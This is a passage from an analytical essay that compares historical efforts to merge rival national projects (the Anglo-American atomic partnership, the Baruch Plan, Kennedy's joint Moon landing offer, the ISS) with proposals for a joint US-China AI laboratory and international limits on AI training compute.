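Britain and the United States agreed that neither would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. On paper this gave Britain a veto over an American weapon. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) finds that the two governments respected this term for the rest of the war, but Britain barely tested it. In 1945 Churchill initialled a minute telling his officials to go along with what the Americans decided. By January 1953 he had to ask Cherwell to remind him of the main events leading up to the bombing of Hiroshima, as the historian Peter Hennessy recounts in the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*.

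Britain and the United States agreed that neither would pass information about the bomb to a third party without the other's consent. Both already had reason to keep the secret, and the promise did nothing to stop spies.

Britain let the American president decide its share of any postwar industrial or commercial benefits, and Churchill "expressly disclaim[ed] any interest" in them beyond what the president considered fair. Britain made this concession to join the project. It addressed the American fear that Britain was using the war to get into a new industry cheaply, and it worked as a side payment in future profits instead of cash.

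A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree on the work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. It had three American members (including Bush and Conant), two British and one Canadian. Its members and their immediate technical advisers could see all information about the project. British and American scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange research freely. The committee would approve "ad hoc arrangements" for sharing information about the design and operation of large plants.

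General Leslie Groves, the American officer in charge of the project, used that last phrase to justify withholding engineering knowledge, according to his biographer Robert Norris in a commentary on Wellerstein's article. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but only one of them, James Chadwick, visited the plutonium works at Hanford, and he went once. Canada had its own laboratories but received very little American information.

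The two countries shared staff at Los Alamos and a top-level committee, but the Americans owned the plants and ran the project. The stronger American project had largely absorbed the British one, which suggests that governments may accept a merger more easily when one side is so far ahead that nobody disputes who will be in charge. Churchill knew his position was weak, and told Cherwell in 1944, "I am absolutely sure we cannot get any better terms". He added that he did not fear the Americans would cheat.

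Conant's worry about secrecy turned out to be justified. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein considers him the most significant of the wartime atomic spies, but also credits the delegation, Fuchs included, with major contributions to making the bomb work. Excluding the British would not have made Los Alamos secure, since the Americans Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also spied there for the Soviet Union.

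### How the merger ended

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after the war, for military and commercial purposes, unless both decided to end it. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) reproduces the text; "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the atomic bomb project. Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the agreement, and he died the following April. American officials then had no authenticated copy, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to a note in the State Department's edition of the signed text.

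In November 1945 Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, signed a memorandum with the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister expressing a desire for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Within months Truman and Attlee were arguing about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, a State Department official, gives both sides.

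Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to the results of the joint project because it had stopped its own work at home during the war for the project's sake. He also complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium supplies, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the agreement he had signed covered only basic science. Nobody had told him it included plant designs, he said, and he would not have signed it if they had. American officials also doubted that it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

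Congress settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946 and which is usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. McMahon's first version would have allowed some scientific exchange with other countries. But in February the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the authorities later imprisoned Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the project's Montreal laboratory. Congress renamed the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information", and the final law allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data. Members did not know they were breaking a promise to Britain, because nobody told Congress about the Quebec Agreement until 1947.

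The spy scandal is good evidence for the security explanation, but the broken promise matters just as much. The United States left the merger while it was ahead, although the partner that is behind is usually the one expected to leave. It already had the bomb, while Britain had given up its own project and could not make up the lost time. Roosevelt may well have meant what he said to Churchill, but he could not bind Congress or his successor, neither of whom had known about the agreement.

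Uranium gave Britain a little leverage. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain built up more than it needed while the Americans ran short. Under a new agreement in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and was released from the Quebec Agreement, including the British veto over using the bomb. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine technical areas, but Arneson admitted that even there the Americans shared less than the British wanted.

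### A British bomb, and a second deal

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The main economic ministers did not attend, although the country was nearly bankrupt. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly" and wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

Bevin's remark about the flag is the best-known evidence that prestige drives states to build their own weapons. Michael Perrin, an official who heard the remark, later recounted it. He also recalled that Bevin had said he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked at by an American secretary of state as he had just been. Bevin wanted standing because it would give Britain influence over an ally it depended on. Brown likewise lists distrust of the United States and a wish to remain a great power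 among Britain's motives, along with the Soviet threat.

Prestige therefore helps to explain why Britain built a bomb once the Americans had shut it out, but Britain was still willing to work with them. In 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, Britain asked the United States for complete collaboration, including on weapons. The two governments were still talking when Fuchs was exposed in February 1950. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, wrote that the talks then stopped and did not resume during his time in office.

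Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Its relations with the United States reached a low point in 1956, when the Americans opposed the British and French attempt to seize the Suez Canal. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans felt vulnerable. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" He suggested pooling their efforts, and Eisenhower, an old wartime friend, agreed.

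In 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share nuclear weapons information with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. Under the agreement, which remains in force, they exchange weapon designs and nuclear materials, but each keeps its own weapons programme. This arrangement is looser than the wartime one and has lasted more than twenty times as long.

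Fear of what Britain would gain explains this reversal better than concern about its security does. British security had looked dreadful for most of the decade. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected in 1951. But by 1958 Britain had a hydrogen bomb, so American help would change its position less. Congress was in effect rewarding Britain for the independent programme that its own earlier refusal had provoked. The Soviet Union had also become a much larger worry than British competition.

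### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's proposal to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control before an arms race began. They also ordered enquiries into his activities.

After Hiroshima the Americans reconsidered. A committee under Acheson and David Lilienthal, who later headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported in March 1946. It doubted that inspectors could police dozens of national programmes, because a plant making fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. It proposed instead that an international authority do all the dangerous work, from mining uranium to enriching it. Nations could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. Inspectors would have an easier job because any enrichment plant not run by the authority would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was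 for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had picked as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It kept international ownership or control of the dangerous work and added punishments for violators, which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The handover would take place in stages. Baruch said a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon.

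Andrei Gromyko made the Soviet counterproposal five days later. Countries would sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Within three months of the treaty taking effect, they would destroy any they had, which at the time meant only American bombs. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The two governments disagreed mainly over who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and hand over its uranium mines while the Americans still had bombs. If the process then broke down, the United States would keep its weapons and know much more about Soviet industry. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would give up their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. Each government had a sensible reason to refuse the other's plan, and neither could offer a convincing guarantee.

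A compromise on inspection alone would not have secured an agreement. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspection of atomic plants but still rejected international ownership. It also expected the United States and its friends to dominate any authority that decided by majority vote, so giving up the veto meant accepting a US say over Soviet industry.

Even if both countries had complied fully, the United States would have kept an advantage, because its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had built one. Kimball quotes a historian who called the plan "emasculated internationalism" for this reason. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations, which probably made agreement harder.

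The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved very little because no system of control could work without the Soviet Union. In June 1948 a Soviet veto stopped the Security Council from endorsing the commission's proposals.

The dispute over which steps should come first is some of the clearest evidence for the commitment problem, and the Soviet objections also show a strong concern with relative gains. Security mattered too, because inspectors would have found a secret Soviet bomb programme already under way. Prestige was at most a secondary factor. These explanations all assume that at least one side would have accepted a fair plan, which historians still dispute. Even Britain's attitude is unclear. Kimball describes the Attlee government as unenthusiastic and repeats a quip attributed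 to Bevin ("Let's forget the Baroosh and get on with the Fissle"), while Brown thinks Britain would have supported such a plan.

The American government dealt with Britain and the Soviet Union in the same year, over a technology it owned outright. It cut back on sharing with Britain but kept buying uranium jointly with it, and twelve years later the two countries made a lasting deal. It could not agree with the Soviet Union on even the first step. Rivalry can explain that difference, but state ownership cannot, because it was the same in both cases. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because Baruch was asking for far more than Churchill ever had.

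### How far nuclear comparisons apply to AI

People often compare AI to the atomic bomb, and some call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Several writers objected to such comparisons in the autumn of 2026. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that they are misdirecting AI policy. She examines three parts of the comparison that she thinks others have neglected: who has command, what safety means, and the Manhattan Project itself. In her view, the American government needs time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a crash programme to build it.

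She compares the president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the heads of AI companies, who can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear strike could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of the order, while the harm from a released model comes later, through what other people choose to do with it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to releasing a general-purpose technology for the public to use and improve.

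In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to such analogies for a different reason. He thinks people find them comforting because they know that the world managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. In his column for Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, he adds that AI came out of the private sector, from search engines and advertising, whereas the Manhattan Project was a government programme from early on.

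Tooze's point about private origins limits how far lessons from the bomb apply to today's AI companies. The point matters less once a government has taken over a developer, because that government would face much the same choice about partners as Roosevelt did. But it would also inherit shareholders, foreign customers and engineers who could resign, which were minor concerns for Groves.

The physical differences between the bomb and AI matter more. British scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing much about how to build a bomb, but after deciding in 1947 to build one, Britain still needed more than five years to test it, because it had to build reactors and make plutonium. A partner that copied a model's weights could be using them within days if it had enough chips. Groves could also let the British into Los Alamos but keep them out of Hanford, whereas anyone with a full copy of the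 weights has the whole model. Security is therefore a stronger reason to refuse an AI merger than it was to refuse the British. Baruch's inspectors would have looked for mines and enormous factories. AI inspectors could look for large data centres, but they would have much more trouble finding a stolen model.

The political lessons apply to AI better than the technical ones because they do not depend on how the technology works. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The McMahon Act illustrates why domestic governance should come first. The American president had signed a promise of full collaboration with Britain, but the Act ended the partnership. An ally that joined an American AI project on a president's promise alone would be taking the same risk.

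## The joint Moon landing that Kennedy proposed in 1963

The Moon landing is a better test of prestige than the atomic bomb, because the bomb was plainly a weapon, while putting people on the Moon had very little direct military value. The rockets did have military value, since they were closely related to the missiles that carried nuclear warheads. In September 1963 President Kennedy proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. His offer was closer to a merger of American and Chinese AI projects than the Quebec Agreement was, because governments ran both space programmes and the two countries were each other's main rival.

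### A contest America could win

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Kennedy sent the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a telegram that day, congratulating him and hoping their nations could work together (National Security Archive, *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space*, 2021). Eight days later, after an American-backed invasion of Cuba had also failed, Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson how to beat the Soviets (*Memorandum for Vice President*, 1961). He suggested a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing, and asked if anything else "promises dramatic results in which we could win".

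Johnson (1961) answered in *Evaluation of Space Program* that a Moon landing was the earliest dramatic project in which the United States could come first, perhaps by 1966 or 1967. He said the goal was "leadership". Brooks (1961), who chaired the House space committee, made a similar case in *Recommendations re the National Space Program* and stressed prestige. On 25 May 1961, Kennedy announced the plan to land on the Moon.

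The CIA could not tell American leaders whether the Soviet Union was going to the Moon, according to The Space Review, an online space magazine. The magazine describes Apollo, the American landing programme, as a response to a perception of American weakness. The Soviet government did not approve its own landing programme until August 1964.

### Vienna, and a smaller agreement

On the day in May 1961 when he called for an American Moon landing, Kennedy told advisers to offer Moscow "a range of choices as to the degree and scope of cooperation", according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). He suggested a joint Moon flight to Khrushchev in Vienna that June. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first.

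Khrushchev's son Sergei, a missile engineer, gave a different reason in The World's *Khrushchev’s son recalls Sputnik, Gagarin ascent in US-Soviet space race* (2019). He said his father feared that American engineers working alongside Soviet ones would discover how weak the Soviet Union was, and that this might provoke a first strike.

A joint programme might have revealed that the R-7, the rocket that made the Soviet Union look powerful, was a poor weapon. The R-7 had launched Sputnik and Gagarin, and it was also the first Soviet intercontinental missile. It was so expensive that Khrushchev cancelled all but four of its military launch sites, his son Sergei said in PBS's *Interview with Dr. Sergei N. Khrushchev*. According to the summary of Khrushchev's memoirs in Time's *Special Section*, he also worried that an enemy could spot the R-7's huge launching pad and destroy the missile before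 it took off.

Time reported that Moscow became more interested in working together after John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962. Kennedy responded with a list of modest projects, including weather satellites and shared data on space medicine. Hugh Dryden of NASA, the American space agency, and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences reached an agreement in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. Cross (2022) argues in *International Cooperation during the Space Race* that people tend to overlook this cooperation when they remember the period. But exchanging weather data is near the bottom of the five degrees of joining forces, while a shared Moon landing would have been near the top.

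In 1962 Khrushchev told an American magazine editor that a joint expedition was technically possible and that only the military character of space rockets stood in the way, according to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of its first joint flight with the Soviets. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* reports that Blagonravov suggested in that year's talks that a ban on military reconnaissance from space would help. The Americans were unlikely to accept one, because satellites had become their best way of counting Soviet missiles.

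### What Kennedy said in private

By the summer of 1963 Apollo was in political trouble. Former president Eisenhower had called it "nuts", and the House of Representatives was preparing to cut Kennedy's $5.7 billion request for NASA. On 18 September Kennedy discussed the problem with James Webb, the head of NASA, and recorded the conversation. The historian John Logsdon listened to the full 46-minute recording for *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (The Space Review, 2011).

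Kennedy told Webb that "putting a man on the Moon really is a stunt" and not worth so many billions. Unless the Russians did something spectacular, he said, the programme needed "a national security rather than a prestige label". Webb was happy to look for one, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was not. When a White House review of the question ended that November, McNamara still insisted that the programme had no direct military applications.

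This is unusually good evidence about motive because Kennedy was speaking privately. He had chosen the Moon for prestige and was now looking for a military justification to keep the programme funded. Logsdon does not think he wanted to abandon the landing. His enthusiasm returned on 16 November, when he visited Cape Canaveral and learned that the next Saturn rocket would lift more than any Soviet one.

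Discussion of the joint landing took up less than two minutes of the September meeting. According to *Rolling the dice on Apollo* in The Space Review, Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger had put the idea into a draft speech with little expectation that it would be used, having forgotten that the president had already suggested it in Vienna. On 20 September Kennedy asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition", and proposed a joint expedition without saying whose rocket it would use or who would step out first.

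NASA's engineers saw practical problems. Robert Gilruth, who ran its centre for human spaceflight, had said days earlier, "I tremble at the thought of the integration problems." Connecting American spacecraft to American rockets was already hard. Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, concluded a few months later that truly combining the hardware would delay a landing well into the 1970s and cost more in the long run. He thought the proposal made sense only politically, as a way to trade the prestige of a landing for better relations and possibly arms control.

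### Congress and the rattlesnake

Two days before the speech, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had told him that "if we cooperate, the pressure comes off". Bundy meant the pressure to land by 1970, but Apollo's funding also depended on that pressure. Members of Congress had voted for a race, and it was not obvious why they should keep paying at the same rate if the Soviet Union was about to become a partner.

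Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, wrote to ask whether Kennedy had dropped the goal. The White House replied that a strong American programme let the country offer cooperation "with no suspicion anywhere that we speak from weakness". Teague told his staff, "I'd just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas." The House subcommittee that controlled NASA's funding came within one vote of cutting it to $4.2 billion, though NASA eventually got about $5.2 billion.

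In December Congress prohibited NASA from spending money on a joint crewed landing without its consent, and it repeated the rule in the next two annual spending laws. Johnson, by then president, called it an "unnecessary and undesirable restriction", according to *The Partnership*. The rule covered a landing with "any other country", so NASA would have needed permission to take a Canadian partner as well as a Soviet one. If Congress had been worried only about Soviet spies, it could have written a narrower rule. The wording fits a wish to keep the achievement American, although members may also have wanted to stop presidents from offering in a speech to share an expensive programme.

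### Whether Khrushchev was coming round

The Soviet press largely ignored Kennedy's speech. On 26 October Khrushchev said the Soviet Union had no current plans to send people to the Moon and wished the Americans success, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev No Plans to Put Soviet Astronaut on Moon*. A reply on 1 November was more encouraging, if ambiguous. On 12 November Kennedy signed a directive putting Webb in charge of preparing specific proposals (CIA, *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters (NSAM No. 271)*, 1963). Kennedy was assassinated ten days later.

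Sergei Khrushchev said in several interviews that his father had been changing his mind that autumn. In the PBS version, the two were walking in late October or November when his father said they should think about the offer and "maybe accept". When Sergei asked about Soviet secrets, his father answered that the Americans could design whatever they wanted anyway, and that the Soviet Union had to save money. Sietzen (1997), in *Soviets Planned to Accept JFK’s Joint Lunar Mission Offer*, reported another motive, that the Soviet Union might gain useful American technology. By 2019 Sergei was emphasising military strength, saying that his father was "ready" to cooperate because the Soviet Union had become able to destroy the United States.

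These motives are compatible, but Sergei's account changed over the years from "maybe" to "ready". The space historian Asif Siddiqi says that almost everything historians know about the Soviet reaction comes from Sergei, and that the Soviet missile forces firmly opposed the idea. Sietzen pointed out that the Politburo and Congress would both have had to approve. In the summer of 1964, Khrushchev approved a Soviet landing at an estimated cost of about $4 billion. That is odd if he had wanted a partner mainly to save money, though by then Kennedy, whom he had begun to trust, was dead.

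Khrushchev was probably reconsidering, but it is much less likely that he was close to a deal. Siddiqi thinks partly declassified files in Moscow may contain more evidence. Sergei's explanation of the 1961 refusal is easier to believe than his account of 1963, because his father's 1962 public remark about military rockets supports the explanation.

His account also complicates the earlier idea that the side that is behind will be keener to merge. Britain's weakness in 1942 was no secret, so it had little to lose by joining the Americans, whereas cooperation would have exposed Soviet weakness that was partly hidden. Frye noticed that the Soviets could learn a lot about Apollo from American trade journals, while the Americans knew very little about the Soviet programme, so an equal exchange of information would have required the Soviet Union to give up more secrets. A government that has exaggerated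 its progress in AI would have the same reason to keep foreign engineers out, even if it badly needed their help.

Johnson renewed the offer. Webb's report of January 1964 recommended that each side keep its "freedom to take independent action", which would have made the arrangement a loose partnership rather than a merger. Its covering letter, Webb (1964), warned that space technology was partly interchangeable with military technology. At the end of April, NASA (1964) told Johnson that the Soviets had still not responded to the American initiative at the United Nations.

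### Cooperation after the race

As Apollo 11 neared the end of the first landing mission in July 1969, President Nixon and the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, were already discussing what to do next. Paine wanted more cooperation, and this time the Soviets were interested. Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a space agreement in Moscow in May 1972. In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and the crews visited each other.

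Apollo-Soyuz was a much smaller undertaking than a joint landing. Each country launched its own crew on its own rocket, and the engineers mainly had to make the two craft fit together and keep their different cabin atmospheres separate. The mission also led to less than its supporters hoped. NASA proposed a later mission to a Soviet Salyut space station, but the Soviets said it was not possible, according to a 1974 White House memo. Americans and Russians did not dock in orbit again until 1995.

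The end of the Moon race is the obvious explanation for the change in attitude, but Soviet missile forces had also caught up with America's. At the same Moscow summit, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreement limiting the two countries' nuclear missiles. By then the Soviets had much less reason than Khrushchev had to fear revealing weakness, so the timing alone cannot show whether prestige or security had been the bigger obstacle.

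The International Space Station followed a more complete political change. By 1993 the Soviet Union was gone, and the planned American station was so far over budget that it survived in the House by a single vote. The Clinton administration brought in Russia, which had years of experience with stations. Security concerns had kept the two programmes apart in 1961, but they were now a reason to combine them, because the administration wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed so that they would not sell their skills to countries trying to build missiles.

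The first part of the International Space Station went up in 1998. Bodner (2015), in *U.S.-Russian Relations on the High Frontier*, calls it "the largest peacetime project in human history". Russia supplied most of the propulsion and the United States most of the electrical power, so neither could easily leave and still have a working station. This gave both a reason to keep their promises. The partnership continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when most other cooperation between the two governments had collapsed.

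### The law on working with China

China never joined the station, and since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises them. NASA can also go ahead if it certifies that a project carries no risk of passing on technology or data important to national or economic security, and that it will not knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. Congress has repeated the rule in successive spending laws. In 2023 NASA had to certify that American scientists could safely apply to study Moon samples that a Chinese probe had collected.

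The 1963 rule covered one spectacular project with any country, whereas the Wolf Amendment applies only to China but covers even routine science, including data exchanges like those Dryden and Blagonravov arranged during the Cold War. Wolf's stated reasons were espionage and human rights. A concern for prestige would not explain why Congress restricts exchanges that hardly anyone outside the field would notice.

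For the United States in 1963, prestige and security were fairly separate concerns. Kennedy wanted the landing for prestige, and his defence secretary could find no direct military use for it, yet Kennedy was willing to share it. For the Soviet Union the two concerns were inseparable, because its reputation and its defence depended on the same rockets, and hiding the rockets' faults protected both.

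The United States and the Soviet Union shared data during the race but did not fly together until it was over. The end of a race was not enough by itself to bring cooperation, since Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's cooperation with China, more than forty years after the United States had reached the Moon. Fear of the particular partner seems to matter more. Waiting for the race to end would be a bad plan for AI, because the safety argument for merging two projects applies while they are still racing.

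## The United States and China: a proposed joint laboratory and an agreed dialogue

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, proposes that the United States and China run a laboratory together and make it the best in the world. The proposal resembles Kennedy's offer to share the Moon landing with the Soviet Union while the race was still on. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on something much smaller: talks about AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

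### The case for a joint lab

Goldstein and Salib think an AI race between the United States and China is dangerous because the winner could gain complete military dominance. They argue that the loser would risk annihilation in a war, so a country that was falling behind might attack before the leader finished. In their view, both countries would be safer if they got the technology at the same time.

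Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament "a nonstarter" because they think the models with military uses will also speed up science, cure diseases and create great wealth. A country that gave up those models would lose these benefits too. Under arms control, the obvious precedent, two countries that agree to build fewer missiles can each spend the money on housing or health care instead.

That is a good argument against giving up advanced AI forever, but a weaker one against a temporary limit. A country that stops training larger models can keep using the ones it has, and misses out on better ones only while the limit lasts. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster is, which Goldstein and Salib do not estimate.

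The paper next considers sharing models. A model is software, so one country can give another a copy and keep its own. If the leading country always shared its newest model, neither could pull ahead. But it might secretly train a better model and share an inferior one. This is a bad form of the commitment problem because the other country might never notice the cheating.

The proposed solution is a joint lab so good that no secret project could beat it. The United States and China would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of two of their most successful developers. For example, OpenAI and DeepSeek might become "OpenSeek". The lab would offer the highest pay in the field, and both governments would put their AI investment into it until it had the world's largest stock of computing power. As long as the lab stayed ahead, each government would know it had the best AI available.

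The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. The two countries would also take roughly equal shares of the computing power used to run finished models. Otherwise, a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival could run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival ran.

Goldstein and Salib also make the usual safety argument for merging, that a single lab would be under less pressure to rush.

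### Whether a government could still cheat

A joint lab would give each government less reason to run a secret project, because each would already have a very good model. But it would also make a secret project easier. Each government would have the lab's latest work and its own engineers inside the building, so a secret team could start from the frontier and try to improve on it.

Suppose the lab's best model has a capability of 12 on some scale and a secret team can raise that to 13. The team builds on whatever the lab produces, so it does not need to match the lab's budget. The lab could protect itself only by improving so quickly that the secret team's additions were soon out of date. Goldstein and Salib seem to rely on this, but neither government could be sure of it in advance.

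The proposal also does not explain what would happen to other developers. If OpenAI and DeepSeek merged, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba could all still compete with the new lab. The two governments might agree to deny other companies money and chips, but each would then want inspectors to check that the other had done so, even though the lab is intended to make up for a lack of trust.

Goldstein and Salib do not say where the lab would be, who would run it, or how the governments would settle disagreements. The location matters because the host could seize the machines in a crisis and send the foreign staff home. A site in each country would avoid that, but it would also give each government everything it needed to continue alone. If the partnership broke down, the race would restart with the two sides almost level, and both would know it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close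 race between teams that know their positions is especially dangerous.

### Staff, chips and credit

Goldstein and Salib would welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers. Ideas already spread between competing companies at Silicon Valley house parties. The companies dislike this, but countries that want to stay level with each other would benefit from it. Such leaks would address part of the security problem, since neither country needs to steal what the other has already shared.

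The lab would still have to protect its work from everyone else. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield writes that many government sites accept only citizens, and some reject anyone with close friends or family in a hostile country, in case somebody threatens those people to blackmail the employee. Much of a joint lab's staff would fail each government's usual test, so both governments would have to relax their rules for what might be their most sensitive project.

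*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Handing over a copy of the best model costs almost nothing, as Goldstein and Salib point out, but it would wipe out that lead. A government that worries about relative gains would find the equal split of computing power even harder to accept. Suppose the United States has 80 units of computing power and China has 20. To make them equal, the United States would have to give China 30 units or wait while China acquired another 60. The two countries would then have to keep adjusting the split as each built more data centres.

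Goldstein and Salib think equal access to AI would preserve the current balance of power. That is doubtful, because what a country can do with AI depends on what else it has. A country with more factories, for example, could build more weapons from the same designs. The United States and China would both gain an advantage over everyone else, which might appeal to them. But the United States would have given its main rival better AI than it had given allies such as Japan.

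Prestige is less of an obstacle to the lab, because each country would have its own version of the model and could truthfully say that no other country had a better one. But neither could say it had beaten the other, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in the AI race. Separate versions also weaken the safety case for the lab. A government that held the base model could remove safeguards that the joint team had spent months adding.

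### Belfield's objection

Belfield wrote in September 2024, seven months before Goldstein and Salib published their proposal, that a joint American-Chinese project is "neither feasible nor desirable". He thinks the United States and its allies would be unlikely to invite China to join even after they had built a successful project of their own, because of the "unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft".

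The feasibility objection is convincing, at least for now. Whether the lab is undesirable depends on whether an American lead makes the world safer. Belfield thinks a clear lead would give the United States and its allies time to test their models properly, and he expects restrictions on chip sales to keep China behind. Goldstein and Salib think China could attack if it expected to be permanently inferior.

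Belfield accepts that China might feel threatened. He suggests that an allied project could reassure it by disclosing when a large training run would happen, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. The project could also share edited safety results and accept monitoring like that in nuclear arms treaties. China would learn that nobody was preparing a surprise, but it would get none of the technology. That might not satisfy a government afraid of being dominated, although it requires much less of both sides.

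### A global project after a limit

Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have already agreed to cap the computing power anyone can use to train an AI model, and asks what should happen before they raise the cap. One option he assesses is creating a single global project. Developers outside it would remain under the cap.

This would fix the main weakness in Goldstein and Salib's plan. Under a cap, a large secret training run would break the agreement no matter how good the global project was. A government would find it much harder to pull far ahead, though countries would still need a way to detect secret runs, and small improvements to the shared model might stay below the cap.

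Finke rates each option on four qualities. The global project scores well on verifiability, since everyone could see whether it existed. He gives it a middling score for accuracy, meaning how well the condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop. Setting up a project does not make AI safe, though it would let the countries spend more on safety without fear of losing a race. The project scores low on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty.

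He doubts that governments would create the project. They would have to coordinate to a perhaps unprecedented degree, and if they succeeded, the project might become powerful compared with any one of them. Few governments would aim for that. Finke also noticed a bargaining problem. If the agreement said that the cap could rise only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could stop the cap from rising by staying out. China or the United States could then demand major concessions for joining.

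Finke therefore recommends a more modest plan, in which the cap would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. Any country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre.

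A limit would make a merger safer to join but less urgent. If the limit worked, the race would already have slowed, so governments would have less reason to accept the risks of sharing a lab. They might still want a shared lab for the benefits of better AI, but then the plan would depend on governments giving up a good deal of control for the sake of medicine and economic growth.

### The danger of going alone

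Refusing to merge has its own risks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a bid for sole control to provoke sabotage, which could escalate to strikes on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites them and lists preventive war among the dangers of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a war is especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. The same commitment problem makes it harder to merge.

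Even a small risk of war could change the leader's decision. In the earlier example with high enmity, the leader preferred racing, worth 0.512, to a merger worth 0.495. If racing also carries a probability *r* of an attack as bad as an AI disaster, it is worth 0.512 × (1 − *r*), which is less than the merger's 0.495 once *r* is above about 3%.

That calculation assumes the worst kind of attack. A successful cyberattack on a data centre might delay the leader by only a few months. The leader could also protect its data centres better or slow down, and either might be easier than sharing a lab with its rival. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge a dispute over whether a country could disable its rival's AI without starting a full-scale war.

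These warnings also depend on the belief that AGI would let one country overpower the rest. Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Fearon all question that belief. If the losers of the race could catch up later, they would have less reason to attack, and both countries would have less need for a joint lab.

### Forty-three simulated races

No country has yet faced this choice with AGI, but players of the game Intelligence Rising have faced a simulated version of it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

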